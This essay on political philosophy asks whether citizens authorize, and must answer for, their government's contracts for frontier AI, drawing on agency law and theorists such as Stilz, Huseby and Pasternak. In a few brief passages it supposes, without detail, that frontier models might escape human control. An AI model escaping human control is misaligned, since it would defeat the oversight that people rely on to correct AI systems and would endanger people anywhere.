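# Do Government Contracts for Frontier AI Carry Citizens' Authorization?

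## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and governments have become their customers. The US Defense Department picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work, as *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported. The list of suppliers keeps changing. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini in the department's AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). By September, officials were preparing to move classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

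Political philosophers have long argued about whether citizens must answer for what their state does. The usual test case is whether taxpayers who opposed a war owe anything to the people it harmed. According to one group of theories, which Anna Stilz and John Parrish defend, citizens of a democracy do, because they have authorized the state to act for them. Contracts for frontier AI are an awkward case for that view because agencies and the president settle most of them with little public debate.

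Suppose a citizen wants AI developed more slowly. Many people share her concern, and 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). She learns that her government has bought frontier AI with public money and in her name. She never voted on the purchase, and she would have had trouble finding out much about it. The news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with the AI companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Is she responsible for the purchase?

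She did not choose the deal and would have voted it down, but that is not enough to make the answer no, since nobody votes on contracts for road salt or fighter jets either. If citizens could disown every act they disliked, there might be nobody who had to compensate the victims of a bad war or a racist policy. The political theorist Huseby, in *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?*, identifies this fear as a central motive for theories of citizens' liability. The fear is reasonable, but it does not by itself show that citizens are liable.

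### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for holding her answerable is short:

1. Citizens answer for what they authorize.
2. Citizens of a democracy authorize their state's acts.
3. Government contracts for frontier AI are such acts.
4. So citizens of a democracy answer for those contracts.

Step 1 is close to a definition, because authorizing someone partly means accepting that what they do on your behalf counts as yours. **Steps 2 and 3 are the ones in dispute.**

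Step 3 requires more than the fact that the state acts when the Defense Department signs a contract. "Such acts" has to mean acts of the kind that citizens authorize, and how much that takes depends on how one reads step 2. If step 2 covers everything a reasonably decent democracy does, step 3 follows almost automatically, but step 2 becomes a very strong claim whose defense must work for secret contracts as well as for famous statutes. If step 2 covers only acts within some mandate, it is easier to believe, but someone has to show that buying frontier AI falls within the mandate. A defender can't use the narrower reading to win agreement to step 2 and then switch to the broader one to support step 3.

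Even if the argument fails, the citizen might still owe something for a reason unrelated to authorization, for instance because she benefits from the deal or is well placed to repair the damage. Showing that she never authorized a contract removes only one ground for holding her answerable.

### Principals, agents and limits

Authorization makes one party's act count as done on another's behalf, so that the other must answer for it. The idea comes from ordinary dealings between people, and the law has developed it in some detail. Lawyers call the person who gives authorization the "principal" and the person who acts the "agent". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is a standard summary of the American rules. Under those rules, agency arises when the principal shows agreement to have the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control,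 and the agent agrees to do so.

An agent has what the Restatement calls actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. That belief has to rest on something the principal has communicated. The principal's private reservations don't count, and neither does the agent's hunch about what would be good for the principal. Authority ends if circumstances change enough that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree.

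Authority has a scope, the limits within which the agent acts for the principal. Huseby illustrates this with an investor who manages a client's money. The client lets the investor choose which stocks to buy, keeps the gains and accepts the losses. But if the investor gambles the money away or trades on inside information, the client is not liable merely for being the client. If the client told the investor to trade on inside information, however, the client has authorized the crime directly and can't point to the limits of a general mandate.

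(Agency law has an exception for outsiders. Someone who deals with an agent can sometimes hold the principal to the bargain if the principal's own conduct made the agent look authorized. The lawyers' term is apparent authority. It matters here mostly as a warning, since a principal's being stuck with a deal does not prove that the principal agreed to it.)

These ideas apply only imperfectly to a citizen and a state. A client hires a broker, gives instructions and can easily end the arrangement, but most citizens were born into their state, and no single citizen controls the Defense Department. A theorist who still wants to call the state the citizens' agent has to explain what stands in for the client's consent and control. Different substitutes lead to very different conclusions about AI contracts, and much of the philosophical disagreement is about which substitute is good enough.

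One can also avoid the agency model by saying that the citizens are the state. Its acts are then already theirs, and nobody needs to authorize anything. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Responsibility for States' Actions*, treat this as one candidate among several. On a narrower conception, the state consists of the legislature, the executive, the courts and the public service. An ordinary citizen is then not part of the body that signed the contract, so something has to connect her to it. Authorization is one proposed connection.

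### What answering for a contract would involve

"Answer for" can mean two things, and the argument is much more plausible on one of them.

A person who bears blame-responsibility for a harm is a fit target of moral criticism for it. Task-responsibility is a duty to help repair a harm and implies no blame. Huseby and other philosophers in this debate often call this duty "liability". Collins and Lawford-Smith make much the same distinction between "culpability" and "obligation", and they point out that each can occur without the other. Someone may have to repair a harm only because nobody else can, or may be fully to blame for a harm they cannot repair.

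Suppose an AI system that the army bought mistakes a bus for a military vehicle, and people die. An official who ignored test results showing that it made such mistakes may deserve blame. But the compensation comes from the Treasury, and so ultimately from taxpayers, including those who voted against everyone involved. Asking them to pay does not imply that they did anything wrong. Authorization theories are mainly meant to show that citizens are liable in this weaker sense, and Huseby says explicitly that on such views liable citizens need not be morally responsible for the harm.

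The difference matters a lot for contracts that few people have heard of. Ignorance often excuses people from blame, at least where a reasonable person would not have known better, but it is a much weaker defense against a duty to repair. If our citizen didn't know the contract existed, she may be blameless and still owe her share of the bill. Her ignorance is a poor reply to the numbered argument unless she can show that people don't authorize what they had no chance to know about.

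Complicity is a separate idea: responsibility for another's wrong that comes from taking part in it or contributing to it. A clerk who knowingly processes a fraudulent invoice is complicit in the fraud, though the fraudster was not acting on the clerk's behalf. Conversely, someone who signs a power of attorney and then goes on holiday has authorized what the attorney does without helping to do it. Complicity and authorization are easy to confuse in the case of citizens, because paying taxes looks a bit like both. Collins and Lawford-Smith note that some philosophers count citizens as complicit in their state's wrongs even when they contributed little. That claim needs its own defense, and showing that citizens did not authorize those wrongs would not refute it.

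Most government software purchases raise no question of responsibility. Buying frontier AI might, because it funds and endorses a kind of development that many people think carries catastrophic risk, including the risk that powerful models escape human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies building the models have called for a slowdown, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China.

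### Lawful, good and authorized

Arguments about AI contracts often slide between three questions: whether a deal is lawful, whether it is good policy, and whether citizens authorized it.

Lawfulness depends mostly on rules about who may spend and who may give orders. An appropriation is a law in which the legislature permits spending for a purpose. In the United States, an agency may use the money only for the purposes Congress provided it for and may not commit more than it has, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* explains. Procurement is the process by which a government buys goods and services. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which calls it acquisition, ties it to appropriated funds and says it begins when an agency establishes what it needs. That point comes well before any company wins a contract, so a good part of the decision is made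 before the signing.

Presidents can shape policy by issuing written directives called executive orders. The Constitution doesn't mention these orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but lawyers accept the power as part of the office, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. A president who wants the government to buy more AI therefore can't use an order to create the power or the money to do so.

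Whether a purchase is good policy depends on what it costs, achieves and risks, but these don't determine whose act it is. If a broker picks a terrible stock within the agreed limits, the client still takes the loss, and a trade outside those limits is unauthorized even if it makes money. Citizens can even authorize something monstrous. Huseby imagines a referendum in favor of ethnic cleansing, and says that at least some of the citizens would then be liable precisely because they had authorized it.

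The most ambiguous word here is "authorized." In Washington it usually means that one part of the government has permitted another to do something, as when Congress authorizes a program. An AI contract can have every such permission and still leave open whether citizens did anything to make it theirs. Critics and officials misunderstand each other as a result. A protester who says "not in my name" may mean only that the deal is reckless, and an official who replies that it was fully authorized probably means that it was legal.

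The questions are distinct but bear on each other. If an agency breaks the law to buy something, that is some reason to think it exceeded any mandate citizens gave it. Huseby goes further, arguing that a government waging an illegal and unjust war has exceeded its mandate, so its citizens have not authorized the war just by belonging to a minimally legitimate state. Even if he is right, it does not follow that every lawful act is authorized. A theorist may hold that authorization requires both lawfulness and something more, such as a real chance to object.

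### From the voter to the company

In a large democracy the citizen never deals with the company that sells the AI. Other people's decisions connect them, roughly in this order:

citizens → Congress and the president → an agency → a company

Voters elect Congress and the president. Congress passes statutes and supplies money, and the president directs the agencies. An agency decides that it needs AI, chooses a supplier and signs a contract. Political scientists describe the steps from voters to agency as a chain of delegation, in which elected politicians are agents of the voters and principals of the officials below them. The law of agency has a similar structure. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. If that rule carries over to politics, a president or Congress can't give an agency a mandate that voters never gave them.

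Authorization could fail at any of these steps. It may fail at the ballot box, where voters choose between a few candidates who each hold positions on many issues. Much depends on salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to an issue and how much weight it gives the issue when voting. If hardly anyone had AI purchases in mind, the election result is weak evidence that voters approved of them. One possible reply is that voters don't approve policies one at a time but give office-holders a broad mandate to make decisions for the next few years. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe this reply without endorsing it. One of the harder questions about step 2 is whether such a broad mandate can cover a technology many voters had barely thought about.

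Congress might approve money in terms so general that few members were thinking of frontier AI. A president might push agencies to make purchases beyond what Congress had agreed to. Voters elected the president too, but that does not clearly supply the missing authorization, since presidents depend on Congress for the money. An agency might stretch its instructions or keep the terms of a deal secret. Secrecy is a particular problem for any theory that relies on citizens' continuing power to object, because citizens cannot object to terms they have not seen.

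The last link is different because a company that sells a model to an agency is normally the other party to a bargain. It has its own owners and plans, and making the sale does not make it the citizens' agent. So even if authorization ran unbroken from the voter to the contracting officer, citizens would answer for the purchase and perhaps for what the payment foreseeably helps to bring about, but not for everything the company goes on to build.

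## Authorizing the state as a whole

Authorization could fail at several points between voters and an AI company, but on one kind of theory most of those failures matter little. On this view, citizens authorize the state as a whole rather than each war, budget or contract. If the state meets a certain standard, its acts count as its citizens' acts, including those they opposed or never heard of. A citizen who would have voted against buying frontier AI is then still responsible for the purchase.

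### Authors and actors

The vocabulary of authorization comes from Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he calls a person who speaks or acts for someone else an "actor", and the person who owns those words and actions the "author". Authority is the right to do an act, and an actor gets it by commission from the person who holds it. An agreement the actor makes within that commission binds the author as if the author had made it.

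Hobbes writes that a multitude becomes one "person" when a single representative acts for it with the consent of every member. Each member still counts as a separate author, who gives the representative authority and owns what the representative does with it. If the members give authority "without stint" (without limit), they own everything the representative does, but if they set limits, "none of them owneth more than they gave him commission to act".

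Whether a contract carries citizens' authorization then depends on how much authority they have given the state. Hobbes wanted subjects to give their sovereign nearly unlimited authority, which few believers in democracy would accept. He also held that anyone who bargains with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so "at his own peril", and that if the authority turns out to be fake, the agreement binds only the actor. By that rule, a company that sold AI to an agency acting beyond its authority would have a claim against the officials but not the public.

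No modern state has the consent of every member, so later theorists need a substitute. Thomas Nagel hinted at one in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), which The Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005) describes as a defense of the limited scope John Rawls gave to global justice. In Nagel's view, a state forces rules on people in their name and expects them to accept the rules as their own, which makes them responsible for the results. He used this to argue that citizens owe economic equality to one another but not to foreigners. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* rejects that conclusion even assuming Nagel is right about responsibility.

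Nagel's claim about responsibility is the part that bears on AI contracts, but he left it underdeveloped. A dictator can also claim to act in the people's name, so we need an account of when that claim is true. Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, says he isn't aware of his state ever having literally acted in his name.

### One public judge

Anna Stilz tried to do so in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011). She starts from Kant's idea that every person has an equal right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's arbitrary wills. People who sincerely respect this right will still disagree about what it involves. Suppose two farmers draw water from the same stream in a dry summer. Each has a plausible view of his fair share, but if each enforces his own view, neither has a secure supply. As Munro reconstructs the argument in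 *Should Citizens Pay for the Costs of Their State’s Unjust Actions?* (2015), private enforcement makes everyone's rights less secure. The farmers need one public interpretation of their rights and someone to give it. Huseby compares this to football, where both teams accept the offside rule but still need a referee to decide who was offside.

Stilz holds that if a state credibly interprets a person's rights, that person necessarily authorizes it, whether or not she agreed to join. She needs its laws to protect her from other people, and on calm reflection she would see that she does better by letting it judge. Because the state is exercising rights that belong to her, she shares the duty to repair the damage it does.

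The state's judgments bind a citizen even when they are wrong. A referee would be useless if calls counted only when both teams agreed, and the same is true of a state. Stilz thinks people gain more from unity and peace than they lose through particular errors. But she holds that an act doesn't bind anyone if it is so badly mistaken that it couldn't possibly pass as an interpretation of citizens' rights.

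Not every state qualifies. Its laws have to take each citizen's interests into account to some minimum degree, and Stilz thinks only a "democratic legal state" manages that. Such a state

- guarantees personal inviolability and basic subsistence;
- protects freedom of belief and expression;
- sets up private rights, such as property, that treat citizens equally;
- gives citizens a democratic voice and a vote.

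These conditions apply to the state as a whole, and none of them concerns what the public wants on a given subject. They also don't limit presidential direction, so a critic can't disprove authorization just by showing that a president, and not Congress, pushed agencies to buy AI. An order with no legal basis raises a different doubt about whether the state or only an official made the judgment.

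Stilz's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She thinks the war was arguably aggressive, and so illegal under the UN Charter. She still holds American and British taxpayers, including those who opposed the war, liable for a share of the damage.

### Needing a state

John Parrish (2009) reaches a similar conclusion in an article with the same title. He argues that to live tolerably well, people need things only a state can provide, such as collective defense, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic services. Because they need these things, they count as authorizing the state's existence. This authorization makes the state their agent and gives them a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something defeats it) to take responsibility for what the state does.

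As Huseby explains, Parrish thinks people grant this authority as a general power, not case by case. The authority also covers some consequences of the kind of state they need. People who need defense need a state with an army, and a state with an army may get into wars. By the same reasoning, it will also buy equipment, eventually including AI. Parrish thinks authorization fails only when the state's claim to be acting for its citizens is extreme and obviously bogus, which is true of few software contracts.

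Parrish asks less of dissenters than Stilz does. In Parrish's view, opponents of a war owe less than its supporters, but could escape the obligation entirely only by permanently cutting their ties with the state. If the same holds for contracts, a citizen who spoke out against buying frontier AI would owe a smaller share of any damage than one who supported it.

It isn't clear how much an appeal to need can justify. Someone who needs an army doesn't necessarily need the army's latest purchase. Parrish can answer that need is meant to explain why the state has authority in general, not to justify each purchase. But then we can't use need to determine the limits of that authority either.

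### Dissent, attention and polls

Suppose our citizen did everything that could be asked of her. She wrote to her senators and voted for candidates who wanted slower AI development, but they lost. On Stilz's view, this does not release her, because she still relies on the state's courts and laws, and the state gave her a voice and a vote. It does not matter that her vote changed nothing, because the argument does not depend on any one citizen having influence.

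On Stilz's account, neither low salience nor hostile polling can defeat authorization on its own. She never claimed that voters approved the government's AI purchases, so her argument holds even if hardly any of them had those purchases in mind at the last election. If the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast were 90% instead of 64%, the state would still be the public interpreter of their rights. A government can pass her threshold whether or not it follows the polls.

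Public opinion and attention could matter indirectly. Citizens' voice and vote must have some real influence, and a government that hid most of its business, or ignored the public on every subject for years, might stop being a democracy in the relevant sense. But that would be a judgment about the whole system, and some secret contracts and one unpopular policy are far from enough to support it. Stilz does not say how much secrecy or unresponsiveness would be enough.

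### Repainting the house

Stilz compares the state to a guardian who manages a ward's affairs. If the guardian has the ward's house repainted when the old paint was fine, the ward still owes the painters, but the ward owes nothing if the guardian runs up gambling debts. Both decisions waste money, but only the repainting was a judgment, though a poor one, about what was good for the ward.

A defender of the contracts will say that, of the two cases, a contract for frontier AI is more like repainting, and can give several good reasons. Defense is one of a state's most central jobs, and the Pentagon wanted these models for national security work. Officials can appeal to the citizens' own safety by saying that a rival country might otherwise get ahead. Stilz's argument about war has the same form. In her example, a state wrongly concludes that an evil regime threatens its people with weapons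 of mass destruction, and it attacks. She holds the citizens liable even though the judgment was gravely wrong. If a mistaken war can count as the citizens' own act, then surely a mistaken software purchase can too. Many purchases are also routine, such as a chatbot that drafts memos for Pentagon staff, which is closer to repainting than most military spending is.

The critic's obvious answer, that frontier AI is a gamble, is weak because guardians also take risks with their wards' money when they buy shares. The ward escapes the gambling debts because the guardian gambled for personal benefit. To put an AI contract in that category, the critic would need evidence about the particular deal, such as evidence that officials signed it to reward a donor or prop up a favored company.

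A better answer is that some dangers are too great for any guardian to accept on a ward's behalf. A guardian might rent the ward's cellar to a fireworks maker while the ward sleeps upstairs. The rent is good, and the guardian sincerely believes the arrangement is safe, but both the fire brigade and the fireworks maker say it isn't. At some point sincerity is not enough, because nobody looking after the ward could reasonably risk the ward's life for rent. If frontier models might really escape human control, a state that pays for their development is risking the security that gave it authority.

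A defender of the contracts can reply that the companies would build the models without the Pentagon's money, so a contract adds only a little to the danger. The defender might add that a rival country is building its own models. Neither reply establishes how large the danger is, but both make it harder to say that no reasonable official could have signed.

Most AI contracts probably pass Stilz's test, largely because even a contract based on a poor judgment about citizens' security can pass. The most likely exceptions are contracts aimed at citizens' own basic rights, such as one for software to track lawful political speech, and contracts whose official purpose hides their real one.

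A passage in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* is awkward for this analogy. Hobbes says that children and people who have lost their reason can't be authors of what a guardian does for them, unless they later recover their reason and judge it reasonable. The ward may have to pay the painters, but for Hobbes the ward hasn't authored the repainting. Citizens already have the use of reason, so if his test applied to them, it would matter whether they judged the purchase reasonable, and the polls would be relevant again. Stilz avoids this by asking what citizens would accept on reflection about the state, not what they think of its particular decisions.

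### How far the mandate runs

Huseby is willing to suppose that needing a state can create authorization, but he objects to how much Stilz thinks it creates. Stilz agrees that people are liable for what an agent does only while the agent stays within its mandate, which is why a client isn't liable when their investor trades illegally. Huseby asks why citizens should then be liable for a war that Stilz herself thinks was probably illegal. If principals were liable for their agents' crimes, he argues, appointing an agent would become very risky, and innocent people would have to answer for malicious people's schemes.

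Huseby doesn't think the appeal to need can fill this gap. People have reason to prefer a state that meets the minimum standard to no state. But they could also have a decent state, by which he means one that sincerely tries to follow international law and the main principles of just war, and they have reason to prefer that to a state that only meets the minimum. If the first preference helps create the authorization, the second should help limit it. The argument can be adapted to AI. Citizens would rather have a state that buys frontier AI recklessly than no state, but they would prefer one that buys it carefully. By Huseby's reasoning, they have authorized careful purchases at most.

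Stilz could reply that Huseby has let private judgment back in. Preferring a more decent state doesn't entitle citizens to disown the decisions of the one they have. If they could disown whatever a more decent state would have avoided, each would disown different acts, and there would no longer be one public judge.

Huseby has an answer to this in the case of war, because international law is itself a public standard. He admits that its limits are vague, but so are the limits that Stilz and Parrish draw. The answer is less convincing for AI purchases. "Careful" has no settled public meaning, and a contract can comply with every procurement rule and still strike critics as reckless. The objection works best against contracts that break the law or rest on a false account of why the government wanted them. Even then there is an exception, since Huseby allows that citizens might be liable for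 illegal acts that a state commits in "spotless good faith". (He thinks citizens should often pay for unauthorized acts too, but on grounds that have nothing to do with authorization.)

Huseby also finds a dilemma inside the state. Before the civil rights laws of the 1960s, American governments kept many Black citizens from voting. Stilz is plainly right that these citizens were victims of state policy and not its authors, but that leaves open whether white voters authorized the state. If they did, a state can count as legitimate while it denies people the vote because of their color. If they didn't, the theory gives the victims no claim on white citizens as a group. Huseby thinks Stilz will most likely have to accept the second answer.

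Government AI could raise the same problem. Suppose an agency bought a system to single out one minority for surveillance. Members of that minority could fairly say that they had not authorized the purchase. Other citizens could say the same only if the state no longer treated people equally enough to meet Stilz's threshold.

### Mistakes with an excuse

Endre Begby argues in *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) that Stilz's theory is coherent but could cover only acts that are unjustified yet excusable. In law, an act is justified if it was permissible in the circumstances, and excusable if it was wrong but the person who did it isn't to blame, perhaps because of a reasonable mistake. Begby thinks that the invasion of Iraq doesn't fit this description, and that probably no other case in recorded history does either.

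Stilz can reply that her theory doesn't require the state's conduct to be excusable. It rules out acts that couldn't possibly be an interpretation of citizens' rights, and a careless or self-serving judgment may still be one. Huseby reports that she extends liability even to some abuses of power. This would bring Iraq back within the theory, but the more inexcusable conduct she includes, the harder it is to explain why the gambling debts are excluded.

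AI contracts may fit Begby's narrow category of excusable mistakes better than wars do. Informed people disagree about the dangers, the technology changes from month to month, and an official who tested a system properly before buying it could be wrong without being at fault. This excuse gets weaker as warnings accumulate, and it is hard for officials to claim surprise when leaders of the companies that sell the models have called for a slowdown. Still, some purchases may well be excusable mistakes, so an objection that is strong against Stilz's view in the case of war is much weaker in the case of AI contracts.

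### Protection nobody asked for

Steinhoff disputes that people authorize a protector, even without consenting to it, by being better off with it. He imagines a Philosopher's Protection Agency that enrolls him against his will and collects fees under threat of punishment. It protects him so much better than the state does that without it he would already be dead. The agency reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbor has bought a gun to kill him, and it takes the gun away. It also orders Steinhoff to carry a gun. If being better off with the agency amounted to authorizing it, Steinhoff would owe the neighbor compensation and would have a duty to carry the gun. He finds the first result highly counterintuitive and the second absurd.

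Stilz told Steinhoff in correspondence that her view is Kantian and concerns our duty to respect other people's freedom. Steinhoff answers with the example of a second agency, which forces him to respect the rights of foreigners. This agency does stop him from violating those rights, but he hasn't authorized it either.

Steinhoff says Stilz doesn't explain what is so special about states, but her argument suggests an explanation. She argues for a single judge who decides for both neighbors, and the Protection Agency works for only one of them. Where a state already exists, the agency is a second armed group enforcing its own view of who may do what, which makes everyone's rights less secure. If the agency grew until it judged for everyone, under equal laws, it would in effect be a government, and it would seem less strange that its members owed something for its mistakes.

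Steinhoff says that even if the agency let its members elect its leaders, they still wouldn't have authorized it. A restaurant owner who can vote on which mafia boss will extort money from him is choosing the lesser evil, not authorizing the extortion. Steinhoff thinks voting is nothing like giving a lawyer power of attorney. He also calls Stilz's democracy condition ad hoc, because a protector can interpret someone's rights reasonably without winning an election.

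He is right about power of attorney, but Stilz doesn't need the comparison. She can say that a body that interprets everyone's rights has to give everyone a say to treat them as equals. This gives the vote a place in her theory without making it an act of authorization.

The problem is that if neither consent nor voting creates the authorization, "authorize" no longer refers to anything a citizen does. Saying that our citizen authorized the Pentagon's AI purchases means only that she lives in a tolerable democracy that made them. Anyone who thinks responsibility must come from something a person does will want a theory based on participation or consent instead.

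### Obeying and paying

Even this thin kind of authorization might be enough to make a citizen pay reparations, though Munro thinks it isn't. A citizen can have good reason to obey a state that makes mistakes, because such a state is better than none. But Britain would not collapse if a British citizen refused to contribute to reparations for Iraq, so this reason doesn't show that she owes the money. Munro asks why British opponents of the war should pay when German opponents needn't.

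Stilz can answer that Britain was exercising the rights of British citizens, not Germans. Similarly, an American who opposed a Pentagon AI contract would owe something that a like-minded Canadian would not. Munro replies that nobody can hand over a right she doesn't have, and nobody has a right to fund an unjust attack, so the war was not an exercise of anyone's rights.

The rejoinder also applies to frontier AI, since a model that escaped control could hurt people anywhere. No American has a right to expose Kenyans to that danger for the sake of American security. Stilz considers this objection in the case of war, and replies that the state takes over the job of interpreting the basic right, and can bind its citizens even when it does that job badly. But it can't bind Kenyans that way, and Massimo Renzo (2025) points out in *Fighting Unjust Wars* that mistaken orders are especially troubling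 when the victims are not subject to the authority that issued them. Stilz doesn't say, however, that victims must accept the state's judgment. They keep their claim to compensation, and her theory is about who should pay it.

Steinhoff argues that the theory is mostly redundant even for that purpose. On Stilz's view, citizens of a democratic legal state have a duty to obey its laws. If Congress taxes them to compensate the victims, they have to pay because it is the law, and they would owe the same tax even if the United States had harmed nobody. If Congress forbids compensation, they have a duty not to pay. Task-responsibility makes a difference only when the law leaves compensation up to them.

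Stilz disagrees. In a reply that Steinhoff quotes, she says that citizens whose state has no reparations scheme have a duty to campaign for one, and perhaps to pay voluntarily if the campaign fails. Steinhoff asks why they would have a duty to pay where the state has prohibited it. That is a fair question because Stilz's theory puts so much weight on obedience, but it doesn't apply to the duty to campaign.

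Suppose Congress has neither funded nor forbidden compensation for the families in the case of the AI system that mistook a bus for a military vehicle. On Stilz's view, our citizen should press for a compensation law and pay her share under it, even though she opposed buying the system. She can still oppose the next purchase.

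## Theories that require participation, control or consent

If Stilz and Parrish are right, our citizen can authorize a purchase without doing anything. Many philosophers think this standard is too weak and look for something she does, or could do, that connects her to the state's acts, such as voting, paying taxes or keeping quiet when she had a chance to object. They disagree about what counts, and about whether it makes her blameworthy or only liable for a share of repairing the harm.

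### Accessories at the ballot box

Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) argues that citizens of a democracy are complicit in political injustice, and so bear moral responsibility for it, because they help to cause it. One vote almost never decides an election, but it changes the count, and a president who wins by a wide margin can claim a mandate that a narrow winner can't.

The terms he uses are familiar from criminal law. People who deliberately bring about an injustice together are "coprincipals" in it, like two people who rob a bank. People who elect representatives who then act unjustly are usually only "accessories", like the friend who lent the robbers a car without asking many questions. (These aren't principals in the agency-law sense.)

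In Beerbohm's view, voting for the loser doesn't free a citizen from complicity, because she still supports and benefits from the institutions through which the winner governs. Not voting doesn't free her either, because people can become accessories by failing to reform unjust institutions or by remaining ignorant of what those institutions do. She can at most reduce what Beerbohm calls her "complicity footprint".

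A citizen's main duty is to think. She has to work out some rough principles of justice, test them against opposing arguments and share them with her representatives. She can't rely on party labels alone. She needn't take part in public deliberation about every policy, but where she sees an injustice she has to protest and try to offset it.

This duty is easier to meet for AI contracts than it sounds, because it concerns principles rather than procurement records. Someone can have a considered view about what dangers a government may impose on people without having heard of a single contract. Her ignorance of a particular deal isn't much of a failing if she has such a view, but it is a poor excuse if she has never thought about the subject. Low salience therefore matters to Beerbohm's argument, but it matters more whether the public ignored something it could easily have learned or officials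 made it hard to learn.

One worry is that a vote is a very crude way to influence anything. Voters use the same ballot to judge the last term and to guess about the next one. They don't know which decisions will come up, and they see little of how representatives bargain in private. If someone chose a senator because of hospital closures, and the senator later voted for money that an agency spent on AI, the voter seems a rather distant accessory. Beerbohm can accept this, since accessories bear less responsibility than coprincipals. It is harder to see how he should rank a voter who backed a decent-looking candidate, one who backed a hopeless candidate on principle, and one who stayed home in disgust.

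Beerbohm's argument about complicity also applies only to injustice, so a critic who wants to use it must first show that an AI contract is unjust, perhaps because it exposes people to serious danger without a good enough reason. Stilz's theory doesn't require this step, because on her view citizens authorize the state's good decisions as well as its bad ones. For Beerbohm, majority opposition matters only if people act on it, and telling a pollster that AI is developing too fast doesn't offset their complicity.

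### Doing one's part

In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak asks when it is fair for people who protested against a policy, or never knew about it, to pay a share of the compensation for the harm it caused. Her main answer is that most citizens of democracies take part in their state, and people who take part in something should share its costs even if they aren't to blame for what went wrong.

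According to Stephanie Collins's review of the book, though, Pasternak turns to participation only when none of her other rules applies. She would first make the blameworthy pay, but she thinks this is almost never practical. If the harm came from a reasonable attempt to protect residents' rights, everyone should pay roughly the same amount. Other rules cover rich populations whose state did something egregious, people who benefited, and residents with a special tie to the victims. An AI purchase might well fall under the rule about reasonable attempts if officials bought a system to protect the public and tested it properly. Pasternak could then spread the cost without asking who had participated.

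Pasternak relies on the idea of a "participatory intention", from Christopher Kutz's work on complicity. A person has this intention if she means to do her part in a joint project, or at least knows that what she does contributes to it, even if she dislikes the result. Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, recalls Pasternak's example of a pacifist scientist who works in a laboratory funded by the defense ministry. The scientist shares authorship of the state's military actions despite being a pacifist. Ordinary citizens do their part by voting and obeying the law.

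The joint project is running the state, not any particular policy. Everyone knows that a state sets its own goals and will sometimes choose ones they hate, so a protester who obeys the law is still participating. Schwenkenbecher gives the example of Spain in 2003, when polls found that more than 90% of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the war in Iraq. On Pasternak's view, the government could still charge them for compensation. If opposition on that scale doesn't release citizens from liability, neither does the opinion of a smaller majority of Americans that AI is developing too fast.

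Participation also has to be genuine. By Collins's account, a citizen participates genuinely if she could stop without undue hardship but carries on, or if she would carry on even if stopping were easy. This excludes people whom an authoritarian state has trapped or brainwashed. It also excludes people who feel deeply alienated from their state, a feeling Collins describes as common among national minorities such as Scots and Catalans, and oppressed minorities such as African Americans. Because the test is a citizen's attitude toward her country rather than toward the contract, a patriotic critic who campaigned against an AI contract owes her share, while someone who regards the state as an alien force may owe nothing for a contract she likes.

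Pasternak makes another exception for deception. Citizens can be authors of policies they don't know about, but not if the state misleads them about what they are taking part in. She distinguishes "deep" secrets from "shallow" ones. As Schwenkenbecher explains it, a deep secret conceals something citizens would no longer consider part of the common project, while ordinary intelligence work involves only shallow secrets. A classified contract for software that sorts satellite pictures is probably a shallow secret. If officials publicly demanded safety tests but secretly promised a company it could skip them, the promise would be a good candidate for a deep secret.

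### Taking part in what?

Any theory that depends on people's attitudes has trouble when those attitudes are missing or mistaken. Schwenkenbecher points out that many citizens obey the law out of habit or fear of what the neighbors would think, and have no intentions about the state. Pasternak says participation doesn't require continuous awareness, but Kutz's account seems to require some reflection, and it is unclear how much would be enough. The theory may also excuse the wrong people. Professional criminals don't mean to support the state they exploit, and someone who believes a conspiracy theory may be as alienated as someone the state has really mistreated. Schwenkenbecher suggests that people who claim to be alienated should have to show that they took reasonable care in forming their beliefs. Without such a rule, someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot secretly runs the Pentagon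 could avoid a bill that better-informed citizens have to pay.

Participation can also be conditional. Suppose our citizen is glad to take part in the American state as long as it doesn't gamble with everybody's lives, and would reject her membership if it did. If she then learns that it has, it seems odd to treat the taxes she paid on that condition as evidence that she was an author of the gamble. Pasternak can answer that citizens know the state will decide such things for itself. That answer works well against someone who invents the condition afterwards, but less well against someone who held it all along. In practice this exception would probably be small, because someone can want slower AI development without being willing to give up on her country over a Pentagon contract.

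Steinhoff's more basic objection is that Pasternak's 2013 article confuses taking part in a group with taking part in each thing the group does. He imagines voting "guilty" on a jury that deadlocks because the other eleven jurors vote "not guilty". By law the defendant goes free, then kills again. Steinhoff finds it implausible that he himself took part in freeing the killer or owes the victim's family compensation.

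The example doesn't show whether dissent is what frees the juror from owing the family compensation. We don't normally make jurors pay for honest mistakes, so the other eleven wouldn't owe it either.

In his other, better example, a corporation with its own private army lets people around the world join and elect its chief executive from five candidates. Two women in Sudan join, hoping to limit the damage, and vote for the least disgusting candidate. He wins and invades Liberia. The women meet all of Pasternak's 2013 conditions, but it is hard to believe that the invasion is partly theirs.

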